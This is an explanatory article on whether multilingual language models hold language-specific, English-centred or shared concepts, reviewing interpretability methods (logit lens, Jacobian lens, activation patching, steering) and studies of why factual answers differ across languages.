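# Do language models hold language-specific concepts that compete to determine factual answers?

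## What would it mean for language-specific concepts to compete?

A multilingual language model is a program trained on text in many languages to continue text in any of them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Ideally, a model would give the same factual answer to equivalent questions in different languages, which researchers call cross-lingual consistency. In practice, the same question can get one answer in English and another in Japanese, and sometimes both answers are correct, but in different places.

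One explanation is that some of a model's concepts, the internal activity that represents meanings, are language-specific: their content, and not only their wording, depends on a particular language. On this view, a question can activate several of these concepts at once, and the strongest determines the answer. This explanation combines three claims that need different evidence: that a concept is present in the model, that it competes with another, and that it causes the answer. Separating them requires some knowledge of how a model works.

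### From question to answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the beginning of the residual stream, a running record at each text position that every layer of the model reads and adds to. A layer is one step of the computation, and large models have dozens. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the process as a simple sum:

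stream after layer j = stream after layer j−1 + output of layer j

A layer's output depends on the stream at the current position and all earlier ones. A layer typically has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, followed by a feedforward network, which processes each position separately.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, and obtains a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores s into probabilities:

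p(token) = exp(s(token)) / sum of exp(s) over all tokens

The probabilities add up to one. A token can therefore lose probability merely because the score of another token went up.

Researchers commonly treat a concept as a direction in the residual stream, the list of numbers a model computes at each token position. These numbers mark a point in a high-dimensional space. The further that point lies along the direction for Canada, for example, the more strongly the model represents Canada at that position. Several directions can be active at once, and they overlap to some degree because a model has more concepts than its stream has dimensions.

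Factual recall uses all of these mechanisms. The text "The capital of Canada is" names a subject (Canada) and a relation (capital of), and the model must supply the answer (Ottawa). Roughly, the earlier layers gather much of what the model has learned about the country at the word "Canada", attention carries the part that fits the relation to the end of the text, and the last layers convert it into the token "Ottawa". The actual process is less tidy, and a question in another language adds steps.

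### Reading and changing internal activity

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a readout, a ranked list of words. The readout is reasonably accurate near the end of the model but less so in earlier layers, where a direction may not yet mean what it does at the final layer.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduced the method. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the stream shifts the final layer at the same and later positions, then averaged the result over a thousand texts. They applied this average to the layer's activity before the unembedding matrix. The J-lens then lists the words that the activity tends to make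 the model say, immediately or later, across many contexts. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the text nor the answer, 8.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts, copy the residual stream at a chosen layer and position from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. If the output changes, the copied activations carried information that the model can use.

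Steering adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the stream while the model is running. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) describes a simple way to make one. Subtracting the activity for "hate" from the activity for "love" gives a vector that should make the output more loving when it is added. A related intervention, the concept swap, exchanges the strengths of two concept directions and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged.

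Researchers can only observe a model with the two lenses, and they use patching, steering and swaps to test causes. The J-lens directions come from calculated effects on the output, but those are average effects, so a word can appear in a readout without affecting the task at hand. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages, one of them in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whatever the task was. Swapping Spanish for French changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but had no effect when the model only had to continue the passage, which it still did in fluent Spanish.

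Steering can push a model's activations outside their normal range, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction can change an answer, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

### What can depend on the language

The most obvious thing that could be language-specific is the word form. Dumas and colleagues write CAT for the concept to distinguish it from the words for it, such as "cat" in English and "Katze" or "Kater" in German. A difference in word form alone does not change the facts about the concept.

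A model also needs a language signal, the part of its internal activity that represents which language it is reading or should write. Schut and colleagues sketch how this signal could combine with a fact. The activity for "capital of Canada" would be an Ottawa part plus an English part, and the activity for the Dutch "hoofdstad van Canada" would be the same Ottawa part plus a Dutch part. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a different task, in which adding a direction for "antonym" to a model's activity made an antonym more likely. The surrounding prompt determined the language of the antonym, so the direction represented the idea of an antonym without specifying a language.

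The content of a concept is harder to define. It consists of the concept's associations, including how close it is to other concepts. A wedding dress is usually white in English-language text and often red in Chinese, so a model might learn two rather different concepts for words that a dictionary would give as translations of each other. *Double Trouble* (2026), which also uses the wedding dress as an example, compared models trained on English alone with matched models trained on English and a second language. In all 32 comparisons, adding the second language changed where English concepts lay relative to others, and the change was larger than the difference between English-only models that started from different random numbers. The content of a concept therefore depends on the languages in the training text. But this is a difference between two models, and competition would require two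 versions of a concept in the same model.

Finally, a stored fact links a subject to an answer, and some facts have several valid answers. According to *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), a model asked about a public figure with dual citizenship may strongly prefer the nationality most salient in the English-speaking world. The concepts of the person and of nationality could be the same in every language, and only the strength of the links would have to differ for the answer to change. So different answers in different languages are not in themselves evidence of language-specific concepts.

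### Shared, English-centred or language-specific

There are three main hypotheses about the form in which a multilingual model handles meaning, and Schut and colleagues set them against each other.

Under the hypothesis of a shared concept space, a model represents a meaning the same way in every language. Dumas and colleagues model the activity for a concept in a given language as the sum of a concept part and a language part. In their model, the two parts lie in perpendicular regions of the stream, so either can change without the other. If this is right, a steering vector computed from French text should work about as well on German output as one computed from German text. Averaging the activity for LEMON over several languages and patching the result into a translation task should also not harm the translation, because the concept part is the same in every language.

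Under the English-centred hypothesis, the model makes its main decisions in a representation closest to English, or to whichever language dominated its training, and converts the result into the output language near the end. If so, English words should appear in the middle layers while the model writes French or Chinese, and English steering vectors should work better than vectors from the output language. The averaging test does little to test this hypothesis, because an English-like core would also survive averaging. English words in a readout are not decisive either, because a lens has to describe even a language-neutral concept with some word from the vocabulary, and that word may well be English.

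If concepts are language-specific, meaning and language cannot be cleanly separated. Steering vectors should work best in the language they come from. An average over five languages should mix five different concepts, and translation should get worse. A concept that researchers copy from one language into another should keep its original associations.

A model could fit more than one of these headings. It could have a single representation for LEMON but separate ones for meanings that lack a close equivalent in other languages. Dumas and colleagues tested very simple concepts and note that they did not study words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", roughly the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. Such words are also hard to study with the lenses. The J-lens in its basic form can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, and a word that long and rare is unlikely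 to be a single token in a model's vocabulary.

### Calling an ambulance

The answer to "What number do I call for an ambulance?" depends on the country. The number is 911 in the United States, 119 in Japan and 120 in China, where 119 reaches the fire brigade. If the question doesn't name a country, a model has to ask for one, list several or assume one. The country it assumes is its local default. Language is a rather poor guide to the right default, since a German speaker needs 112 in Germany but 144 in Austria or Switzerland. Even so, Wang and Suresh (2026) found in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* that chatbots gave China-specific answers to questions about laws and public services more often in Chinese than in English.

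Suppose that a model answers 119 to the ambulance question in Japanese and 911 to the same question in English.

If the model has a shared concept space, the Japanese words activate the same concepts of an ambulance and an emergency number as the English words would. The language signal makes Japan the likely country, and Japan together with "emergency number" retrieves 119. Replacing Japan with the United States, either in the question or inside the model, should produce 911 in an otherwise Japanese sentence.

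In an English-centred model, the middle layers work with something close to the English phrase "emergency number", which English text links very strongly to the American number, 911. That makes 911 likely to be active even though the question is in Japanese. The model answers 119 only if the cues for Japan outweigh 911, so its mistakes should lean towards 911.

If a model has language-specific concepts, the Japanese phrase activates a concept of an emergency number that already includes 119, so the model does not need to work out a country. Patching this concept into an English question should also transfer 119, even though nothing in the English text points to Japan.

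Answers alone cannot show which of these accounts is right. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which researchers simulated a suicidal crisis with a range of chatbots. When the user stated no location, most of them gave American emergency numbers. Scienceline reports that 18 of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care did this. An English-centred model would give these numbers, but so would a model with fully shared concepts and an American default.

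Varying the language and the country separately is more informative. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, thirty times in each. The patient had a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea. The model rated the symptoms as almost equally severe in every language, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the Japanese rate to 46.7%, and adding one that placed the patient in Tokyo lowered the English rate to 6.7%. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical customs.

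The results fit the shared-concept account's step in which the model infers a country from the language, but that step does not fully explain them. If language mattered only through the inferred country, naming the United States should have brought all six languages to about the same rate. Instead, the rates ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese, a gap too wide to attribute to chance even with thirty runs per language. The language, or the wording in each language, must have had some other effect. Wong tested one model with one set of symptoms and measured only its outputs, so the inferred country is itself a conjecture about what happens inside the model.

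### Three degrees of competition

"Competition" can refer to at least three different situations, none of which requires the competing concepts to be language-specific. Japan and the United States could be concepts shared across languages and still compete to determine the answer to the ambulance question, with the language of the question only making one answer more likely. The claim that language-specific concepts compete therefore needs separate evidence that the content of those concepts depends on a language.

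The weakest claim is that two candidate readings are present together. A candidate reading is one of several interpretations of the input that a model could act on, such as "an ambulance in Japan" or "an ambulance in the United States". A lens can support this claim if it shows both readings at the same position and layer in the same run. Averages over many runs can mislead, because they would show both readings even if the model represented only Japan in half the runs and only the United States in the other half. The dominant concept at a given point is the candidate most strongly represented there, whether or not it decides the answer.

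A stronger claim is that both candidates affect the answer. The Spanish passages show why a readout is not enough to establish this. Researchers have to intervene, for example by weakening the United States direction to see whether 119 gains on 911, and then weakening the Japan direction to see whether 911 gains on 119. The strongest candidate can decide the answer even if the candidates don't affect each other before the final step, because each adds to the score of its own number and the model gives the number with the higher score.

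The strongest claim is that one candidate suppresses the other, meaning that more activity for the first causes less activity for the second. Other effects can look like suppression. If 119 has a score of 3, 911 has a score of 2, and no other token matters, softmax gives 119 a probability of 73%. Raising the score of 911 to 3 lowers the probability of 119 to 50%, even though the score of 119 hasn't changed. Overlapping directions cause a similar problem inside the model, because adding activity along one direction changes the measured strength of any direction that overlaps with it, even before the next layer runs. Convincing evidence would be that strengthening one candidate at one layer weakens the other in *later* layers by more than the overlap can explain.

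Evidence of this last kind is the hardest to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports "some degree of competition" among concepts for a place in the limited set the J-lens picks out. It leaves open whether this resembles the all-or-nothing selection that one theory of the human brain describes.

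## Why can the same factual question get different answers in different languages?

Researchers can measure how much a model's answers depend on the language of the question without looking inside the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, put the same questions to six models in ten languages. On a set of 898 questions about particular people, places and things, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only the question, got 59.9% right in English, 58.7% in German, 42.2% in Bengali and 40.1% in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini dropped from 52.7% in English to 26.1% in Bengali. All six models did best in English, even Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, which got 32.6% right in English and 23.9% in Chinese. The test probably favours English, since the researchers translated an English benchmark.

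*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that inconsistency between languages has moved to harder tasks as models improved, and that it is more common for rarer facts. Some of this inconsistency is random, since a model can also give different answers to the same question asked twice in one language. This random variation is larger in languages with less training text. Comparisons between languages therefore need several answers per question. Zhao and colleagues took the most frequent of three answers, and the baseline in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* used ten at each of two levels of randomness.

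### When documents disagree

Chatbots often answer from documents as well as from memory, and the documents may contradict each other. Volunteers write and update each language edition of Wikipedia independently, which leads to factual inconsistencies between them (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*).

Zhao and colleagues' framework, called CLEAR, has four tasks. The first is the test from memory described above. In the second, the model also receives a passage in the language of the question, and in the third the passage is in another language. In the fourth, it receives two passages in different languages that contradict each other. Two rates describe how a model responds to a single passage:

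stubborn rate = share of initially correct answers that stay correct after a misleading passage

persuasion rate = share of initially wrong answers that become correct after an accurate passage

When the passage was in the language of the question, the stubborn rate averaged 13.4% and the persuasion rate 81.0% on the questions about people, places and things. The stubborn rate varied little between languages, from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese. It was 28.4% on a second set of 1,000 true-or-false questions that require more reasoning. Zhao and colleagues treat a higher stubborn rate as a sign of firmer memory. However, their prompt told the models to answer from the passage, so the low rates may be largely due to the models following instructions.

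The fourth task gives a clearer result. On questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer correctly from memory in both of the languages involved, it was right 66.0% of the time when the question was in the language of the accurate passage, but only 29.1% when it was in the language of the misleading one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a question activates the model's beliefs in the question's language, which then bias its choice of passage. There is some evidence for this. When the question was in the language of the accurate passage, GPT-4o-mini was right 66.4% of the time if it could answer correctly from memory only in that language, and 59.5% if it could do so only in the other. But this 7-point gap is much smaller than the 37-point gap above, which cannot come from different memories because the model could answer those questions correctly from memory in both languages.

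The language of a question can decide between two answers even when the model has not stored a version of the fact in either language. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used facts more recent than each model's training data, and kept only questions that the model got wrong in both languages without help. They then gave the model one document in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. When only the non-English document contained the fact, the five larger commercial models found it about equally well whichever language the question was in. When the documents contradicted each other, all eight models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English document's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that document's language than when it was in English.

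When a model answers from memory, its answers may differ between languages for at least four reasons. It may fail to retrieve a fact when asked in one of the languages, or it may retrieve the fact but state it wrongly. The language of the question may also suggest a different country, or a word in the question may have a different meaning in another language.

### Facts a model cannot reach from one language

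If a model has learned a fact but cannot retrieve it from a question in Italian, working through the question in another language might help. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models and 17 languages. One of its two benchmarks, ECLeKTic, covers twelve languages. Its questions are about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of them, and are posed in the others.

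Direct answers were right 38.4% of the time. Translating the question into English and answering it there raised this to 47.6%. The best approach with a single attempt was to have the model consider where the fact came from and choose a language accordingly. Reasoning at similar length in the question's own language helped less:

| Language of the reasoning | One attempt | Best answer selected from 13 attempts | At least one of 13 attempts correct |
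|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | 44.6% | 50.6% | 71.6% |
| Language chosen by the model | 53.1% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

Changing the language helps more than extra reasoning or extra attempts would explain. The results in the last column are partly due to lucky guesses, which are more likely with thirteen attempts, as Diskind and colleagues acknowledge. That column also shows that many of the facts occasionally come up in the language of the question, so they are hard to retrieve but not inaccessible.

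In one example, the model was asked in Italian where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz, an Argentine lawyer, earned his law degree. Working in English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible guess, but working in Spanish, it correctly answered the National University of La Plata. Another example is less convincing because the model could have inferred the answer from the question. Asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district, it found the answer in Spanish but not in English, but the company is also called Preconsa.

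Working through other languages also made answers more consistent. On the second benchmark, which covers more widely documented facts, direct answers in two languages agreed 49.8% of the time. Combining answers from thirteen languages raised agreement to 74.1%. Most of this gain came from higher accuracy, since correct answers necessarily agree, but accuracy alone would have raised agreement only to 68.1%.

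### Facts a model knows but gets wrong

A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is out of reach. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that models usually favour the same answer in both languages but are less certain of it in one. They describe this with the softmax function. If z is the list of scores for the possible answers, then

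probabilities in the original language = softmax(a × z)

probabilities in the other language = softmax(b × z), where b is smaller than a

Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With a multiplier of 2, the first answer has a probability of 87%. With a multiplier of 0.5, its probability falls to 51%, so it is still the most likely answer, but the model gives one of the others almost half the time.

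This can be tested using only a model's outputs. Taking the majority answer from many attempts in each language should increase agreement between the languages if the model favours the same answer in both, and reduce it if the model favours different ones. Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each of five models and found that agreement increased. They estimate that the models favoured the same answer in both languages for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, and for about 95% of questions on a multiple-choice test that mixed languages.

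One ECLeKTic question, drawn from a Hindi article, asks when Kreeda Bharti was founded. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in Hindi (1992), and its answers in other languages were scattered around that year. Piratla and colleagues argue that a model without access to the fact could have guessed any year from 1500 BC to 2024. That is a rather weak comparison, because a model that could identify Kreeda Bharti only as an Indian sports organisation might well guess a year in the late twentieth century.

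Random variation also doesn't fully explain Diskind and colleagues' results on the same benchmark. Thirteen attempts in the language of the question should have cancelled out much of the variation, but they did worse than thirteen attempts in languages the model chose. Each of the two explanations probably accounts for some of the errors, and names seem to matter for both. When Piratla and colleagues left the names in a question in their original language and translated the rest, Google's Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost. In the Preconsa example, the English attempt failed because the model misread the Japanese spelling and looked for a "Prikon" district.

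### Answers for different countries

The answers to some questions, like the one about the ambulance number, depend on the country. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short prompts about laws and public services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. They used three sets of instructions, which produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator labelled the country each answer applied to.

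Without added instructions, the models often compared countries or kept to general principles instead of assuming one country. Even so, models from American developers gave China-specific answers to 42.9% of the Chinese prompts and 0.4% of the English ones. When instructed to give a single answer, the seven models together assumed the United States for 74.5% of English prompts and China for 53.3% of Chinese ones. The developer's nationality does not explain this, because Chinese models assumed the United States for 81.1% of English prompts. In all seven models, the prompt's language shifted the assumed country in the same direction under every set of instructions.

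The cause is less clear. Wang and Suresh suggest that English terms for public institutions appear mostly alongside American ones in the training text, and Chinese terms alongside those of mainland China. They could not rule out later training on human feedback, hidden instructions from the companies, or the translation itself. The Chinese prompts also used simplified characters, standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one asked about *xingzheng fuyi*, the mainland's legal term for a kind of administrative review. A model could infer the country from these details without generally treating Chinese as a sign of China.

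### Words with different meanings

The last cause is a difference in how speakers use a word and its translation. It is the hardest to recognise because the translation can look perfect. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, argue that a multilingual model cannot always meet both of two standards. Cross-linguistic consistency requires the same answer to the same question in every language, while folk-consistency requires answers that match how ordinary speakers of each language use the word.

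Their example is knowing how to do something. In one story, a person who has never skied learns about skiing from textbooks and videos. In an earlier survey by Mizumoto, 19% of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers who were asked about the Japanese equivalent, *shitte-iru*. In another story, a person gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. 79% of English speakers but only 17% of Japanese speakers said that this person knows how to sing well.

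The two differences run in opposite directions, so Japanese speakers can't simply be more generous or stricter about knowledge in general. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the words express different concepts. The English phrase depends more on whether the person can perform the action, and the Japanese one more on whether the person knows how it should be done. A true English sentence can therefore become false when correctly translated into Japanese. If a model gives the same answer in both languages, it will disagree with most speakers of one of them. To match most speakers of both, it has to give different answers to the same question.

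The second half of this dilemma is open to question. If the words express different concepts, the two questions ask about different things, and a yes to one is compatible with a no to the other. Mizumoto and colleagues defend the translation by pointing out that ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL reliably turned one phrase into the other and back. That shows the translation is conventional, but not that the meanings are the same. A model could satisfy both standards by saying that the person has learned the technique but cannot yet ski, which is true in either language. The conflict is real when the model must answer yes or no, as it had to in their experiment. The table shows how often people and models said yes:

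| | Skiing, English | Skiing, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o without the chatbot | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 21 of 100 | 0 of 20 |

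Only Copilot matched the human pattern, and not reliably. In a swimming story closely parallel to the skiing one, it answered no in Japanese all five times. When told that its answers differed between languages, it agreed that this was an inconsistency instead of defending the two meanings. ChatGPT and Claude were consistent, but not because they applied the English concept everywhere, which would have produced a yes for singing in both languages. The survey is good evidence that the standards can conflict in people's ordinary use of the words. The chatbot results come from a handful of trials in 2024 and are much weaker evidence that any model has learned both concepts.

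### Why answers cannot reveal the concepts

Copilot's answers in the table are what we would expect from a model with separate English and Japanese concepts of knowing how, but a model with a shared concept space could also produce them. It might represent each of "has learned the technique" and "is able to do it" the same way in both languages and use the language signal to determine which one matters for the answer. It would then answer no in English and yes in Japanese for skiing, and the reverse for singing, as Copilot did.

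Identical answers are no more informative than different ones. ChatGPT might have a single strict concept that requires both technique and ability, or it might equally have two concepts and a tendency, acquired in later training, to say no when in doubt. Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on GPT-4o, so developers can produce quite different patterns of answers from the same underlying model. Mizumoto and colleagues note that neither matching nor differing answers show whether the representations match. They also argue that representations matter little here, because the meaning of a word depends on how people ought to use it. That may be a good reason to judge chatbots by their answers, but it does not help to explain what causes them.

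The other differences are just as ambiguous. A model might have a separate Spanish representation of Stiglitz that includes his university, or one representation of him in all languages, with a link to La Plata that is too weak to outweigh the one to Buenos Aires unless Spanish text strengthens it. The answers about unemployment insurance have the same ambiguity as those about the ambulance number. Unlike Wong, Wang and Suresh did not vary the country separately from the language.

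### Which differences are errors

*Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that separates factual discrepancies from cultural ones in multilingual question-answering systems on maternal and infant health. "What is jaundice?" should get the same factual answer everywhere, but the answer to "Who assists in childbirth?" can properly vary by region.

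By this standard, if a model gives incompatible answers about Stiglitz's degree or the founding of Kreeda Bharti, at least one of them is wrong, whether the model could not retrieve the fact or retrieved it but expressed it wrongly. A model can also repeat the same mistake in every language, so matching answers are not necessarily correct.

Two answers can each be correct for a different country, but the one for China is still wrong for a Chinese speaker who needs unemployment benefits in Germany. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location or state which country they have assumed. Ki and colleagues argue that when documents contradict each other and nothing indicates which is right, the model should report the conflict in whichever language the user asks.

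A word's meaning can also legitimately differ between languages. "No" in English and "yes" in Japanese may both be correct answers about the person who learned skiing from books. Any attempt to steer a model towards one answer in every language therefore risks replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

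## Do models use one set of concepts for all languages, and is it English?

About 90% of the training text for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of models, was in English. Only 0.17% was German and 0.13% Chinese, though each share still came to billions of tokens. The models handle both languages fairly well, and a common explanation was that they work in English internally. According to one 2023 article, the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, February 2024) quotes this line and is an early test of the idea.

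### From "fleur" to "flower" to Chinese

The test prompts contained no English. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur", for the model to translate (*hua*). The researchers applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt at every layer. The top word was the English "flower" in the middle layers and *hua* in the last layers.

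Wendler and colleagues repeated this on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), using 353 translation prompts from German, French and Russian into Chinese. They chose Chinese words that are a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary and have a single-token English equivalent, so they could follow the probability of both words from layer to layer. In the first half of the layers, neither word had noticeable probability, and the lens spread probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined while the Chinese word's slowly grew. The Chinese word became the more probable of the two only near the end, and its probability jumped in the last five layers.

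The English stage does not depend on a request to translate, which might itself encourage a detour through a third language. It also appeared in two other tasks. When the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, the English word again came first. When the model only had to repeat a word, the English word still rose first for French, German and Russian, but for Chinese the two words rose together.

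One explanation is that the model uses English as a pivot, translating the input into English, working out the answer there and translating it back. Another is that the middle layers represent an abstract concept that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, so the lens shows the English word.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the second explanation because activity in the residual stream lay partly at right angles to the directions for individual tokens in the middle layers, and aligned with them only in the last few layers. This is easier to explain if "flower" is the closest label for an abstract concept than if the model had produced the English word and then worked from it. But the researchers only observed the models, and the two explanations predict much the same readouts, so choosing between them requires interventions.

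### English for nouns and verbs

A year later, Schut and colleagues concluded that English plays a larger role. They studied four models with openly available parameters, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Google's Gemma-2-27B, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B and Cohere's Aya-23-35B. They had the models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, rather than answer with a single word.

In one example, Llama continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake. The logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" at earlier layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it showed no English equivalents for the grammatical words "du" and "le". In a Dutch sentence about people who grow their own food, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the verb "kweken", so the model may have planned the word.

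The researchers had each model write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the readouts. They marked words such as "water", which is spelled the same in Dutch and English, because a readout cannot show which language the word belongs to. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but at least in Llama and Aya, prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did.

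The share of words that appeared in English first also differed between models. In Mandarin text, it was 71% in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. Schut and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on English if its training covered more languages. That fits Aya, which covers 23 languages and is the only one of the four whose listed training languages include Mandarin. Language coverage doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama, which the researchers tentatively attribute to size because they think smaller models have less room for separate representations. But Aya used English least, and it has half as many parameters as Llama.

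The absence of English for grammatical words is harder to interpret. A model might choose such words late and directly in the output language. The test may also miss some of them, since "du" corresponds to two English words, "of the", and Mandarin has no articles. A missing English word also doesn't mean that each language has its own grammar inside the model. Brinkmann and colleagues, cited by Schut and colleagues, found that two smaller models share representations of grammatical concepts across languages.

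### Steering with English

The readouts could be an artifact of the lens, so Schut and colleagues also intervened on the model. For each of 72 words, they wrote ten sentences and ten prompts in each of five languages. They used the sentences to compute a topic vector, meant to make the model write about a topic such as animals, and used a separate language vector to keep the output in the intended language. An attempt succeeded if the model used the target word in its sentence without repeating itself or producing nonsense.

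Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. Of the three hypotheses, only the English-centred one predicts this result, which is the most direct evidence for it.

The advantage of English steering vectors has another possible explanation. A steering vector is estimated from a small number of sentences. Models trained mostly on English may represent a concept more clearly when the input is in English, in which case an English vector would be a more accurate estimate of a concept that all languages share. Comparing English vectors with averages over several other languages would help to separate the two explanations. The advantage may also be small. Schut and colleagues mention that Wu and colleagues, who ran similar tests, found English steering equal to or only slightly better than steering in the output language.

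Vectors for the same concept in different languages had quite similar directions, particularly in the early middle layers, which suggests that they share a large component. Part of the remaining difference came from the language itself, and adding a language vector reduced it, as we would expect if the activity were the sum of a concept part and a language part.

### Mixing one fact in two languages

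The same researchers tested this sum on facts, using questions about capital cities in English, German, Dutch and French. To find the layers that matter for recalling a fact, they first disrupted a model's activity until the model could no longer give the right answer, then restored the original activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the answer back. The important layers were similar in all four languages, so the models recall the facts at a similar stage of the computation, but they may not use the same representation.

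Next, they mixed the activity for the same question in two languages:

mixture = a × activity("hoofdstad van Canada") + (1 − a) × activity("capital of Canada")

If each activity is an Ottawa part plus a language part, every mixture contains the whole Ottawa part, because a and 1 − a add up to one. Changing a changes only the balance between Dutch and English, so the answers should stay correct while the output language shifts, and they did. Accuracy on the mixtures was generally between the accuracies in the two languages. The models also tended to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues take as further evidence of an English-centred space.

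The experiment is weaker evidence of a shared fact than it looks, because Ottawa and many other capitals have the same name in all four languages. If a model had two separate representations of Canada's capital, both would raise the score of the same token, and a mixture of them could well do the same. A better test would use a question whose answer differs between languages. For example, mixing the English and Japanese versions of the ambulance question would show whether the answer changes from 911 to 119 along with the language.

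### Separating a concept from its language

Dumas and colleagues, including Wendler, used activation patching to test whether a model can change a concept and its language independently. Their main experiments used the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 32 layers, and the same kind of translation prompt as the "fleur" test.

Each trial combined two translation prompts. The source prompt was to translate a German word, such as the one for "book", into Italian, and the target prompt was to translate a French word, such as the one for "lemon", into Chinese. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position of the source prompt, after a given layer, into the same place in the target run. They then let the model finish the target run and recorded the probabilities of "lemon" and "book" in both Chinese and Italian, counting all valid translations of each word. They repeated this for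 every layer with 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the patch | Most likely output | What the copied activity had replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | the output language only |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | both |

The middle row shows that the model determines the output language before the concept, and that the language can change while the concept stays the same. By layer 12, the last position already represents Italian as the output language, so the patch replaces Chinese with Italian. The last position does not yet represent the concept. Later layers still have to copy it from the earlier position where the model read the French word, and that position still represents a lemon.

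The opposite combination, "book" in Chinese, did not occur in this experiment. Dumas and colleagues produced it by patching the position of the word to be translated instead of the last position, at one layer and all layers after it. When the patch began at any layer up to 15, the model very reliably wrote "book" in Chinese. Patches that began later failed because the last position was no longer taking information from the word.

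These results show that researchers can change the concept and the output language separately, but not yet that the concept is independent of language. The model might represent a specifically German version of "book" and use a separate procedure to turn German concepts into Chinese words. Dumas and colleagues point out that the first two experiments fit both this possibility and a language-independent concept.

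### Averaging a concept over five languages

Their third experiment was designed to decide between the two. They took the same concept from five source prompts, in which the word to be translated was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. They averaged the activity over the five and inserted the average into the prompt for translating from French into Chinese. If concepts are shared, the concept part survives:

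average over five languages = BOOK + average of the five language parts

If concept and language are fully entangled, a procedure for turning German concepts into Chinese words would have no German concept to work on, so the probability of the correct Chinese word should fall.

Instead, the probability rose. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain came from combining languages, not from having more examples. The researchers compare the effect to a majority vote.

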